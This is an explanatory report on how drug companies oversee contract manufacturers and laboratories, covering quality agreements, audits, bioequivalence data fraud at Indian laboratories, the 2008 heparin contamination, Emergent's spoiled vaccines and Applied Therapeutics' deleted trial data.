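A client can veto the next firm in line and still be unable to see the rest of a long chain. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* therefore calls for a direct written contract between the manufacturer whose Qualified Person certifies the batches and each site that makes, imports, tests or stores them before certification. It allows a "chain of contracts", with other companies in between, only as an exception and on nine conditions. Among other things, the certifying manufacturer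 must have access to every contract in the chain, assess in writing whether the arrangement works, and accept any change to a contract before the change takes effect. It must also ensure that all the parties are audited and appear in a diagram of the supply chain.

Seeing past the accountability horizon takes a lot of work. Under these conditions, the certifying manufacturer needs enough qualified staff to review the records from every site, however many companies are involved. Many firms would presumably find it easier to sign the direct contracts.

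The current text of chapter 7 dates from 2012 and came into operation on 31 January 2013. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2028 for a final revised text, which is to incorporate outsourcing guidance that regulators have already published.

### A table with one blank cell

Many firms set out the division of work in a table. The short example below is for a hypothetical owner that sells a heart tablet in two strengths and pays a contractor to make and pack it.

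| Task | Who does it | Who checks or approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Training the packing staff | Contractor | |
| Maintaining the packing machines | Contractor | Owner reviews the maintenance records twice a year |
| Testing the finished tablets | Contractor's laboratory | Owner receives every result, including failures |
| Bringing in a subcontractor | Contractor proposes the firm | Owner, before any work moves |
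| Releasing a batch for sale | Contractor's quality unit approves its own work | Owner's quality unit makes the final decision |

Nobody has filled in the quality agreement to show who checks the training. The owner redesigns its cartons, leaving only a coloured stripe to distinguish the two tablet strengths, and sends the contractor new packing instructions. The contractor trains its day shift on them, but the temporary workers on the night shift get the old instructions, and one of them puts the stronger tablets into cartons for the weaker ones.

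Nothing in the other four rows catches the mistake. The machines are in good order, no subcontractor is involved, and the tablets pass their tests because nothing is wrong with them. The owner's quality unit sees a signature beside the packing check and releases the batch, and patients take double their dose.

Both firms would be in trouble, the contractor for breaking the training rule for drug factories and the owner for selling a mislabelled product after failing to oversee the packing. A drug's owner is in much the same position as a clinical trial sponsor, which keeps any duty it hasn't assigned. Filling in the cell would hardly have changed who was legally responsible, but it would have given somebody at the owner a reason to ask for the night shift's training records before the new cartons arrived.

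Real agreements have also left responsibilities unassigned. One owner hired a laboratory to test its products before release, but their agreement didn't specify who would validate the laboratory's methods. The owner hadn't ensured that anyone did, and FDA sent it a warning letter, which Pharmaceutical Technology quotes. Another contractor shipped drugs to the United States without expiry dates because it understood that its customers were doing the necessary tests. It asked them who was responsible only after FDA's inspectors raised the problem.

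A filled cell can also be wrong. Vilvet used an outside warehouse that had declared GMP "not applicable" to its work and hadn't trained its staff in it. Storing drugs is a GMP activity, so FDA concluded that Vilvet should never have approved the warehouse, according to ECA Academy.

### When the agreement stays in a drawer

People in the industry have complained for years that these agreements become paperwork. The lawyer Cathy Burgess told a conference that she was amazed to find clients relying on "simple check lists of responsibilities" that often had no enforcement provisions, according to Alston & Bird's *Cathy Burgess Comments Featured on PharmTech Talk* (2012). Pharma Manufacturing's *Managing Contract Partners* also warns against "checklist Quality Agreements based on legal boilerplate". A firm can fill in and sign a template without changing how it works.

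FDA's warning letters give the complaint some support. Over four years, one contractor that made a sterile solution received more than 1,500 complaints about leaking, underfilled and empty bottles. It investigated them and tried to fix the problem but never told the owner, although the quality agreement required it to. Owners break their promises as well. ECA Academy's *Contract Manufacturing as a Topic in a new Warning Letter* reports that Sircle Laboratories didn't keep commitments in its own quality agreements and failed to review its contractors' production records.

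Warning letters are a poor measure of how often this happens, because FDA writes them when something has gone wrong, not when an owner properly refuses a change. They do show what can happen when firms leave responsibilities vague. One owner decided over the phone with its contractor whether to release finished products, and some went on sale although neither firm had tested the identity and strength of their active ingredients. According to ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter*, in August 2026 FDA warned Safrel Pharmaceuticals, which had no written responsibilities for overseeing its contractors and didn't ask for certificates showing the test results of the drugs it received. Even a plain checklist would have prompted the firm to ask who was supposed to get the certificates.

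A written promise gives other people something to enforce. Because the bottle maker had agreed to report quality problems, FDA could cite it for not following the agreement and point out that its failure to report might have delayed the owner's own report to the agency. The agreement would have been more useful if it had set a threshold, such as requiring the bottle maker to notify the owner after the tenth complaint about the same fault. But even a precise clause relies on the contractor to count complaints honestly and notify the owner. To find out that the bottle maker hadn't done so, the owner would have had to send someone to the plant to read the complaint file.

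## What do audits of contractors catch, and what do they miss?

An owner audits its contractor when it sends someone to read the contractor's complaint file. Auditors work for the owner that hired the contractor, while inspectors work for a government regulator. Audits are good at finding neglect, such as blank logbooks and untrained staff. They are much worse at finding fraud by people who keep their paperwork consistent, as drug companies learned with three Indian laboratories between 2014 and 2024.

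### The audit cycle

A company usually conducts its first audit of a contractor before signing anything. Suppose a drug company wants a laboratory to measure how much of its drug reaches volunteers' blood. The company asks for the laboratory's procedures and past inspection results, then sends an auditor to look at the freezers, interview the staff and trace a few old samples through the records from arrival to result. After work begins, the auditor returns for routine audits, perhaps every year or two. An implausible result or a tip from a former employee may lead to an audit "for cause", focused on the suspected problem.

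After each visit, the auditor writes up the findings and usually grades them as critical, major or minor. If a freezer's temperature log is blank for three weekends, the laboratory's corrective action is to find out whether the samples in it are still usable. The preventive action might be an alarm that calls somebody at home when the freezer warms up. The company should check that the alarm is installed and works before it closes the finding. This step is easy to neglect because a written plan is easily mistaken for a repair. The next section describes a vaccine maker, Emergent, where problems persisted after audits had identified them.

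Section 3.11.2 of ICH E6(R3), the clinical trial guideline, leaves most details of an audit to the sponsor. It doesn't make audits compulsory, since the section opens with "When performed" in the European Medicines Agency's text. A sponsor that does audit needs written procedures on what to examine, how often, and whether to visit or work remotely. The audit must be separate from routine monitoring, in which monitors get errors such as a wrong blood pressure reading corrected. An auditor who finds such an error should ask why the monitor missed it.

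The auditors must be independent of the trial or process they examine, and qualified by training and experience. But the sponsor appoints them, and they may be its own employees. The rule stops people from auditing their own work, but it doesn't help when an auditor's employer doesn't want to hear bad news.

Sponsors can't audit everything, so they should fit their audits, like other oversight, to each trial's risks. They should consider how many people are in the trial, how complex it is, how much danger participants face, what problems have already come up, and how important the trial is to the application for approval. All three laboratories specialised in short studies of familiar drugs in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Such a study looks low-risk on most of these measures, even if the drug's approval depends entirely on it.

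### Who gets to read the report

Under the same section, regulators should not routinely ask for a sponsor's audit reports, in order to preserve the "independence and value" of auditing. They may seek a report case by case, when they have evidence or suspicion of serious violations or during legal proceedings.

An auditor who expects a regulator to read the report has a reason to write it cautiously. The company's lawyers will want to see the draft, and "the staff invented these temperatures" may become "documentation practices could be improved". The auditor will report the worst findings by phone instead of writing them down. Some companies would also audit less if regulators read the reports. A private report can describe problems bluntly, which helps the people who have to fix them.

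The confidentiality that allows this candour also keeps audit findings from other people who need them. A laboratory may work for thirty drug companies, each of which sends its own auditor and files its own report. If one company discovers invented data, it can quietly take its business elsewhere while the laboratory keeps working for the other twenty-nine. The exception for suspected violations is of limited help, because the regulator needs grounds for suspicion and the best grounds may be in the report. Information passes more easily from regulator to company, since FDA may tell an owner what its inspectors found at a contractor's plant.

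The rule makes good sense for blank temperature logs but is harder to defend for fabricated data, because the people at risk include patients taking other companies' medicines. Regulators could leave the reports private and still require a company to notify them when its auditors find evidence of fabrication.

Confidentiality also makes it hard to judge how well audits work. When an auditor catches a dishonest laboratory before the contract is signed, the public doesn't hear about it. The known cases are therefore mostly audit failures, which can show what kind of misconduct gets past an auditor but not how often this happens.

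### Three laboratories

GVK Biosciences, Semler Research and Synapse Labs all ran bioequivalence studies. To sell a generic copy of a medicine, a company has to show that its version delivers the same amount of the drug into the blood as the original, but it doesn't have to repeat the original trials. Volunteers take the copy and the original on different occasions, staff draw blood at set times, and a laboratory measures the drug concentration in each sample. If the copy delivers too much, patients may suffer more side effects, and if it delivers too little, the medicine may not work.

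In May 2014 inspectors from ANSM, the French medicines regulator, spent five days at GVK's site in Hyderabad. They found manipulated electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in all nine trials they examined. The manipulation had gone on from at least July 2008 until 2013. According to the French version of the European Medicines Agency's findings, *Conclusions scientifiques et motifs de la suspension des autorisations*, the systematic nature of the manipulation and the number of staff involved pointed to serious failings in GVK's quality system.

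The electrocardiograms were not essential for showing bioequivalence, as ANSM (2014) told the public that December. But people who falsify heart tracings may falsify other data too. EMA's human medicines committee invited GVK to show that the problem was confined to certain years, trials or people. GVK couldn't, so the committee treated every bioequivalence study with clinical work at the site since 2004 as unreliable. According to EMA's *GVK Biosciences*, around 700 forms and strengths of medicines were on the list for suspension, while around 300 others stayed on sale because their makers had data from elsewhere. Each strength of a tablet counts separately, so the number of different drugs was much smaller. The committee knew of no patient who had been harmed.

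Some of the companies replied that other audits and inspections of the Hyderabad site had gone well. The committee answered that those visits might have missed serious violations. Sellers of the osteoporosis drug alendronate argued that GVK had only handled the volunteers, and that a different contractor had analysed the blood. The committee rejected this as well, because a good analysis can't make samples from an unreliable clinic reliable.

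At Semler, in Bangalore, the fraud involved substituting volunteers' blood samples. FDA inspected the laboratory from 29 September to 9 October 2015 and found a spreadsheet on its server that recorded the substitutions. For one study, the spreadsheet matched volunteers 41 to 60 with twenty others. The inspectors asked Semler to plot the drug concentrations for each pair, and FDA wrote in a letter to the company that the resulting curves were almost identical. Semler's staff could not explain this during the inspection.

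The World Health Organization, which vets medicines for use in poorer countries, had sent its own inspectors in January and December 2015. They also found manipulated data, and the organisation concluded that several employees had colluded, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *WHO says Semler Research manipulated data and warns repeat studies may needed* (2016). Pharma Focus Asia's *Semler gets WHO notice of concern* (2016) reports that the inspectors found the manipulation by comparing concentration curves, and that it affected at least five studies.

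FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2016) told drug companies to repeat their Semler studies at another laboratory. FDA also changed the rating of generics already approved on Semler's data, to show that it no longer had enough evidence to treat them as interchangeable with the originals. It had found no reports that raised serious safety concerns. In July 2016 EMA recommended suspending the European medicines that relied on Semler alone. Its announcement gave no total, and trade press counts varied. FDAnews' *EMA Suspends 136 Drugs Over Flawed Bioequivalence Studies* gave 136, while Citeline's *Semler Dirty Data* gave over 200 in the headline and close to 300 in the article.

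Semler sued FDA for $50 million in 2018. According to *A Rogue CRO Employee, a Suspect Spreadsheet, and now a $50m Lawsuit* (Brennan, 2018), Semler claimed that a rogue employee, working with former colleagues at a competitor, had planted the spreadsheet while the other staff were at lunch. It also said that FDA had inspected one of its facilities six times before, and that an independent audit had found no evidence of manipulation.

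A saboteur could plant a spreadsheet, but that wouldn't explain why the blood of so many different people gave nearly the same readings, and WHO's inspectors had found matching curves too. The independent audit is also less helpful to Semler than the lawsuit suggests. By FDA's account, the outside consultants saw the same worrying patterns in the data and could find no physiological explanation. They also found transcription errors and poor sample storage, but no direct evidence of switching in the laboratory's records, even though they knew exactly what FDA suspected before they started.

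Spanish inspectors examined Synapse in Pune remotely, in November 2020 and again in 2022. They looked at studies from 2009 to 2019 and, in more than twenty of them, found several pairs of volunteers whose concentration curves overlapped. EMA's *Assessment report* (2024) describes this as consistent with somebody duplicating the results, and notes that Synapse failed to rule out intentional misrepresentation. It does not find that named people committed fraud. The inspectors also found that Synapse could not show that its computer systems protected the data from alteration.

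The companies that had used Synapse had a better defence than GVK's clients. They pointed out that several European countries, the British regulator and the FDA had inspected the laboratory and found it compliant, and that sponsors had monitored every study on site. EMA's committee did not dispute that past visits might have gone well, but gave them little weight because violations of this kind are difficult or impossible to detect during an inspection.

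According to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024), the committee reviewed over 400 medicines and in December 2023 found enough other evidence for only around 35. The companies asked for a re-examination, which added one more product to that group. EMA also records that the European Commission made the outcome binding on 24 May 2024, though national authorities could postpone a suspension for up to two years if patients had no good alternative.

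In all three cases the companies selling the medicines bore much of the loss, whether or not they had been careless, because a sponsor is responsible for its data. The regulators only had to conclude that the data were unreliable, not prove that a sponsor had supervised its contractor badly. A sponsor without other data lost the right to sell the product.

### How the curves gave the fraud away

A laboratory testing a generic drug has a reason to swap blood samples. Regulators usually require the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's, including the margin of error, to fall between 80% and 125%. A few volunteers who absorb the generic poorly can push a study outside that range. Replacing their samples with blood from volunteers whose results came out well moves the average ratio towards 100%. It also shrinks the margin of error by making the volunteers look more alike.

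The swap can still be detected, however. People absorb and break down drugs at different speeds, so two volunteers who take the same tablet normally have visibly different blood-level curves, while two samples of the same person's blood differ only by a small measurement error. An investigator can therefore compare every volunteer's curve with every other and look for pairs that are more alike than two people's should be. One such pair might be a coincidence, but twenty in one study are very hard to explain innocently. Some of Synapse's clients suggested that the volunteers processed drugs at similar rates because they were related and of the same race. The committee replied that this could not produce exactly the same blood levels over time.

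An auditor on a site visit is unlikely to make this comparison. Auditors sample the records and check that each volunteer's file is complete and matches the laboratory's results. If the swapped tube is labelled 41 and the results are recorded under 41, the file passes. A study with 60 volunteers has 1,770 possible pairs. If twenty of those pairs are duplicates, as in the Semler spreadsheet, an auditor who picks six volunteers at random has only about a one in six chance of picking both volunteers in even one duplicate pair. To spot the duplicate, the auditor would then have to think of laying one curve on top of the other.

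Retesting samples doesn't reveal substitution either, because a second test of the same tube shows that the instrument is reliable but can't show whose blood is in the tube. Semler argued that it had retested some of the samples and got consistent results, which would have been impossible if anyone had substituted them. The FDA disagreed.

Data comparison also has limits. Synapse's clients ran software to detect similar curves, and it flagged only two studies, whereas the Spanish inspectors had found problems in more than twenty. The results depend heavily on which studies are checked, how close two curves must be to count as a match, and who sets that threshold. FDA also suspected that Semler had diluted some samples. Dilution lowers a curve without changing its shape, so a program that looks only for overlapping curves would miss it. No analysis of blood levels would have exposed the problems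 with GVK's electrocardiograms, which inspectors found by going to Hyderabad and examining the trial files.

Even so, sponsors could make this comparison with little extra work, because they need the concentration data for their applications anyway. ICH E6(R3) provides for it as centralised monitoring, in which the sponsor's own qualified staff evaluate the accumulated data. The guideline notes that this can reveal "potentially unreliable data" and help the sponsor decide which sites to visit. An auditor who arrives with a list of eight suspicious pairs can ask for those sixteen volunteers' original records, which is a much better use of two days than reading files at random. The method has also worked at Panexcell, a laboratory in Mumbai, where Austrian and German inspectors found samples from different patients that were "exceptionally similar", according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP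 recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Better methods help little when an auditor would rather not find problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this problem with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required these plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the customer.

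The researchers worked with the state regulator to move about half of the plants, chosen at random, to a new system. These plants no longer picked their auditors but were assigned them at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings agreed with the back-checks.

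Reports under the old system were largely fictional. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms.

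Average pollution in the new group also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Honest reports evidently led plants to pollute less, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on the reports. The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, since the researchers introduced them together. A regulator that copied only the central pool might get a much smaller effect.

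These results apply most directly when the audited company hires the auditor. Semler did this when it commissioned consultants to examine its studies, and so does any contractor that buys a certificate to show customers. Proposals for auditing AI firms, which a later section examines, also have to settle who chooses the auditor and who pays.

A client that audits its own supplier is in a different position, because it pays for the audit but isn't the company being examined. If a contractor's machine chips one tablet in ten, the client has to deal with the complaints, so it wants its auditor to find the fault. The Gujarat experiment gives little reason to distrust this kind of audit.

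But the client and the supplier sometimes have the same interests. A generic drug company wants its bioequivalence study to succeed. If its auditor discovers swapped samples, the company has to pay for a new study and may lose months of sales, and the new study may show that the product doesn't work as it should. If nobody discovers them, the product goes on sale. The company risks a suspension later, but GVK's manipulation had gone on for at least five years before the French inspectors arrived. Such a client has much the same reason as a Gujarat plant to prefer a lenient auditor, and the auditor, who may be its employee, probably knows this.

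Back-checks are probably the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to apply elsewhere, since they work no matter who pays for the original audit. A drug company could have a second team repeat a random selection of its supplier audits and report to someone with no stake in the product's launch date. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would require more cooperation. The thirty companies that share a laboratory could pay into a common fund, let an outside body choose the auditor, and all receive the same report. That would also solve part of the confidentiality problem, because a company that found fabricated data could no longer quietly drop the laboratory while the others kept using it.

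## What happened when drug companies failed to control their suppliers?

Even an honest auditor sees only the firms they visit, and an audit achieves nothing unless somebody acts on the findings. Three American cases show how serious the failures can be. In 2007 and 2008, hospitals unknowingly gave patients contaminated heparin, a common blood thinner. In 2020 and 2021, Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, spoiled enough COVID-19 vaccine for hundreds of millions of doses. In 2024, the FDA sent a warning letter to Applied Therapeutics, a trial sponsor whose vendor had deleted data from a study of sick children.

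### The heparin supply chain

Heparin stops blood from clotting, so doctors give it to dialysis patients and to people having heart surgery. Manufacturers extract it from pigs' intestines, and American companies get most of their raw material from China. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a chain that starts with thousands of small farms. Village workshops turn the intestines into crude heparin. Firms called consolidators mix crude heparin from various workshops into larger lots, which makes it hard to tell whose material went into which vial. A refiner purifies the mixture into the active ingredient, and a drug company makes the finished product.

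Baxter Healthcare supplied about half of the American market. It bought its active ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), an American firm with one plant in Wisconsin and another in Changzhou, China. The Changzhou plant was a joint venture with a Chinese consolidator next door. In *Statement of David G. Strunce* (2008), SPL's chief executive told Congress that SPL held the majority stake.

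Baxter audited the Changzhou plant, but the Senate Finance Committee pointed out in a letter (2008) that nothing ensured the quality of what the consolidators, workshops and slaughterhouses sent to the plant. The failure happened somewhere among those suppliers, further up the supply chain than Baxter had checked.

In early January 2008 FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began to receive reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. Baxter recalled nine lots of heparin on 17 January. A few weeks later the company wanted to withdraw nearly all its heparin, but FDA worked with Baxter to postpone the recall until APP, the other large manufacturer, could supply almost the whole country. In the meantime FDA advised doctors who had only Baxter's heparin to use the lowest dose they could and to give it slowly. Baxter began the wider recall on 29 February.

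### How the contaminant passed the test

The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically altered form of a cheap dietary supplement. The alteration gives it some of heparin's ability to slow clotting, which was nearly all that the standard quality test measured. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) explains that the test was based on the assumption that any contaminant would make the sample weaker.

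If a workshop replaced a fifth of its heparin with chalk, the sample would slow clotting about a fifth less than it should and fail a clotting test. If the workshop used OSCS instead, the sample might pass. The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008) quotes an FDA official's estimate that OSCS cost about $20 a kilogram to produce, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin. At those prices, replacing a fifth of each kilogram with OSCS would save nearly $400.

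Baxter's chief executive told Congress that the company was the target of deliberate adulteration and called the contamination an industry-wide crisis, according to BioPharm International's *Heparin Products the Target of Deliberate Adulteration, Says Baxter CEO* (2008). That defence has some merit, because FDA also believed that somebody had added OSCS to save money. The House investigators reported that manufacturers in 11 countries had received contaminated heparin from about 12 Chinese sources, which is too widespread for one careless buyer to explain.

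The companies had relied heavily on a test that was easy to fool. In its April 2008 warning letter to Changzhou SPL, FDA objected that the plant had set no limits on impurities in its heparin. The plant had replied that international guidance didn't normally call for a full impurity profile of ingredients from animal tissue. FDA answered that the plant still needed to set limits and test every batch against them. Broader testing might have detected an unfamiliar substance, though nobody can be sure.

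The official US standard for heparin now includes a test that uses a strong magnet to examine the structure of the molecules, and another that separates them by electric charge. Both detect OSCS even when it makes up 1% or less of a sample. Devlin and colleagues warn that tests aimed at OSCS may offer poor protection against the next contaminant.

### A missed inspection and a one-day audit

FDA had never inspected the Changzhou plant, partly because it confused the plant with another one. In 2004 Baxter applied to switch its supply from SPL's Wisconsin plant to the new one in China. According to the House investigators, an FDA employee requesting an inspection selected "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical" from a drop-down menu. The employee typed the right reference numbers, but the software didn't check them against the name. FDA had inspected Changzhou Pharmaceutical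 in 2002, for a simple diuretic and an antibiotic, so the official in charge decided that it didn't need another visit.

Besides the clerical error, the same official cited a mistaken belief that the plant made only crude heparin. FDA's eight criteria for choosing which plants to inspect before approval also did not include the plant's location, the difficulty of the process or the frailty of the patients. GAO found that FDA inspected no Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis.

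House investigators conceded that an inspection in 2004 couldn't have caught a contaminant that arrived later. But it might have revealed that the Chinese authorities listed the plant as a chemical factory, not a licensed drug maker. Baxter's records showed that it knew the FDA had never visited the plant.

According to an exchange in Vote Smart's *Hearing of the Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee*, Baxter's auditors spent one day at the Changzhou SPL plant, on 20 September 2007, three years after it began supplying the company. They found few serious problems. Five months later, an FDA investigator and a chemist spent a week there. They found tanks marked as clean that had scratched surfaces and unidentified material stuck to the inside. They also found that Changzhou SPL had rated one workshop "unacceptable" in a preliminary audit but had still used its crude heparin in lots that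 went to the United States. FDA then blocked the plant's exports to the United States.

The House investigators concluded that either Baxter's auditors were "less than competent" or the plant had deteriorated drastically in five months. A more charitable explanation is that the FDA team had a week instead of a day and already knew that patients were falling ill. Even so, Baxter's audit covered incoming materials, and an auditor who compared the plant's list of approved workshops with its delivery records could have noticed the rejected one. That might not have stopped the contamination, because FDA didn't identify the rejected workshop as the source of the OSCS in its letter, and dirty tanks don't produce it.

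### Tracing the contaminant

Epidemiologists and chemists together found the cause. CDC researchers compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that hadn't, and found that the reactions were associated with the use of Baxter's heparin. Chemists then tested 13 lots linked to reactions and found OSCS in every one, according to HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System*. In human plasma, both the contaminated lots and OSCS that the researchers had made themselves set off a chain of chemical reactions that can widen blood vessels and lower blood pressure.

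FDA lacked the instruments and expertise to do all this alone, so it brought in outside scientists, including two volunteers. Both volunteers were paid consultants to firms associated with the contaminated heparin, and one had co-founded a company that was waiting for FDA to approve its own heparin product. GAO criticised FDA for not considering these conflicts before accepting the help. The chemistry looks sound, because other research groups reached the same result.

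Companies tested samples they had kept and found OSCS in crude heparin from as early as May 2006, about a year and a half before doctors noticed a problem. FDA investigators believe that Chinese producers added more of it over time. GAO lists ten countries that had found OSCS in their heparin by March 2008, but of them only the United States and Germany saw a rise in reactions. One possible reason is that American doctors tend to give heparin as a single fast dose, which is riskier.

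Nobody has established who added the contaminant. Chinese officials denied that the contamination had happened in China and turned down FDA's request for a criminal investigation there. One consolidator refused to show FDA's inspectors its laboratory or records, but FDA still classified the visit as "no action indicated" and didn't try to go back. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, a later chemical analysis, concludes that such contaminants are added on purpose in the first steps of production, which points to suppliers at the start of the chain.

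Some of the missing information may have been available. Changzhou SPL kept spreadsheets that could have linked each lot of crude heparin to individual suppliers, according to a letter from members of Congress that Pharmaceutical Technology describes. FDA's criminal investigators didn't use the spreadsheets in their official report.

The heparin industry was slow to change. An FDA (2010) inspection record shows that SPL's Wisconsin plant learned in October 2008 that a finished product might contain OSCS, but its quality department didn't open a formal investigation until September 2009. As late as February 2020, FDA warned another Chinese producer that it couldn't properly trace its crude heparin (RAPS, 2020).

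### What the death figures establish

The House investigators cited at least 81 deaths, and later accounts often say more than 100. There is good evidence that contaminated heparin caused severe reactions, but poor evidence for any particular number of deaths.

FDA reviewed 94 reports of deaths among patients who had received heparin, all filed in the first three months of 2008. It judged that heparin had probably caused three of the deaths, but didn't know whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin. Only 13 reports gave a lot number. FDA knew of five patients who had received contaminated heparin, and it didn't judge that the drug had probably caused any of their deaths. Many of the patients were already very ill and could have died anyway.

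The true number of deaths could still have been large. The FDA's database lists 54 deaths of heparin patients for February 2008, compared with 9 for February 2007 and 2 for February 2009. These raw counts include duplicates, and publicity makes doctors more likely to file reports, but part of the increase is probably real.

*Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014) used a method that didn't depend on anyone filing a report. It compared 220 patients who had heart surgery at a St. Louis hospital during the contamination with 918 similar patients from the same months of other years. Serious complications, such as strokes and pneumonia, affected 20.9% of the first group and 12.0% of the second. The death rate was also higher in the first group, at 5.9% against 3.5%, but chance could explain a difference of that size in a study this small.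 The hospital hadn't recorded which vial each patient's heparin came from, so some of the 220 may have received clean heparin.

Most people who received contaminated heparin seem to have suffered no obvious harm. According to *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections and Contaminated Heparin-Associated Adverse Events*, millions of contaminated doses were likely distributed, but only hundreds of reactions were reported. The figure of 81 is best read as a count of suspicious deaths, and the true toll could be lower or higher.

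### Emergent and the spoiled vaccines

Unlike Baxter's problem, which began several firms away, Emergent's occurred in its own Bayview plant in Baltimore. The plant was making ingredients for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccines when material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. In the spring of 2021, Emergent told FDA that it had lost 15 million doses, and FDA halted production that April.

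Senior executives had heard for years that Emergent's quality systems were deficient, according to a congressional investigation reported in Brooklyn Eagle's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker* (2022). The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) said the Trump administration had paid the company millions of dollars despite warnings that it wasn't ready. When the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021) called Emergent's leaders to testify, it listed failures to maintain the plant, train the staff and comply with FDA standards. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* also mentions inexperienced staff and high turnover.

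The plant's rejected batches were also enough to show Emergent, without an audit, that something was wrong. Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known* reports that Emergent threw away the equivalent of 240 million doses in late 2020 and early 2021, before the public knew of any problem.

Production probably continued because stopping looked worse than continuing to everyone who could have stopped it. The government urgently wanted vaccine during the pandemic, and Emergent had a $628 million federal contract to protect. Emergent employees also made the company's problems harder to see by removing quality tags from batches of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine shortly before an FDA visit in February 2021, according to FDAnews' *Emergent Hid Quality Problems With COVID-19 Vaccines, New Report Shows*.

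Emergent and US officials at first disclosed that 85 million doses had been lost. In May 2022 congressional investigators put the total at nearly 400 million, and that August the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis raised it to 525 million. The plant made the last 135 million between August 2021 and February 2022, after the FDA had shut it down once and production had resumed.

Emergent disputed the figure of 400 million, arguing that manufacturers discard batches for many reasons and that estimating how many doses an unfinished batch would have yielded is very hard, according to Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report*. The investigators were also House Democrats examining a contract that a Republican administration had awarded. Whichever total is correct, a plant that has to reject batches on this scale can't control its process, though the company is right that these weren't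 finished vials and that a quality department is supposed to reject bad batches.

Taxpayers bore much of the cost. The government had paid Emergent $330 million by the time it ended the contract in November 2021. The investigators didn't work out how much of that went on unusable doses, so it would be wrong to call the whole sum wasted. Emergent lost the remaining $298 million of the contract. People may also have waited longer for a vaccine.

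### Applied Therapeutics and the deleted data

Applied Therapeutics, a small New York company, tested the drug govorestat in 47 children with classic galactosemia, a rare disease that stops the body from processing a sugar properly. Fierce Biotech's *Lawsuit accuses Applied Therapeutics of misleading investors before FDA rejection* gives these details, which the FDA blacked out of its *Warning Letter 24-HFD-45-11-01* (2024). The letter covers two failures, one involving a vendor and the other a supplier's label.

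The trial used a commercial web system, Q-global, to record assessments of the children, including some that measured whether the drug worked. On 25 March 2024 FDA gave notice that it would inspect one of the trial's clinics. Two days later a vendor working for Applied deleted data from Q-global for all 47 children at every clinic. This also deleted the audit trails, the automatic logs of who entered or changed each item and when.

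FDA cited Applied for breaking the rule that a sponsor must let officials see, copy and verify a trial's records. It didn't accuse anyone of destroying evidence, though the timing of the deletions looks terrible. Applied replied that the vendor had acted without consulting it. It had recovered the data from a backup, except for 11 tests, for which it still had paper score reports and PDF copies of the answers. It had also blocked further deletions, and it promised to keep its own backups and make sure no vendor could delete files.

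FDA found this inadequate because Applied hadn't explained its new procedures in enough detail and the copies couldn't replace the missing original data and logs. If a paper report gives a child a score of 84, an audit trail can show whether somebody typed 84 on the day of the test or changed it from 74 a year later. Without the originals, FDA could not verify that the results were accurate and complete. As for the vendor acting alone, FDA reminded Applied that the sponsor has "ultimate oversight" of the trial and is responsible for compliance.

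A supplier sent the clinics a weaker product than the label stated, so between March and June 2021 the clinics gave children 80% of the dose the protocol required. At one clinic, this affected at least 19 children. Applied told the clinics about the mistake on 17 June 2021, and they received the correct product twelve days later.

Applied caught and fixed its supplier's error. But two and a half years later, in December 2023, it sent FDA a study report that listed the doses in the protocol instead of the doses the children had received. FDA wrote that this left it unable to judge how the error had affected the results and raised significant concerns about Applied's oversight of its trials.

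Applied played the error down in public. In a regulatory filing quoted in pharmaphorum's *Warning letter adds to Applied Tx run of bad news*, it said that a limited number of patients had received slightly low doses during the early phase, when clinics were still raising the dose. The company may be right that the effect was small. Too low a dose is more likely to hide a benefit than to create a false one, although it could also hide side effects. But FDA can only assess an error it knows about, and its inspectors had to find this one at a clinic.

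Cooley's *Beware of BIMO* (2025) points out that the list of findings FDA gave Applied after its inspection didn't mention the dosing error. The list also described the deletion as affecting 11 children at one clinic, rather than 47 across all the clinics. Applied's first written reply, in May 2024, therefore addressed a much smaller complaint than the one in the letter.

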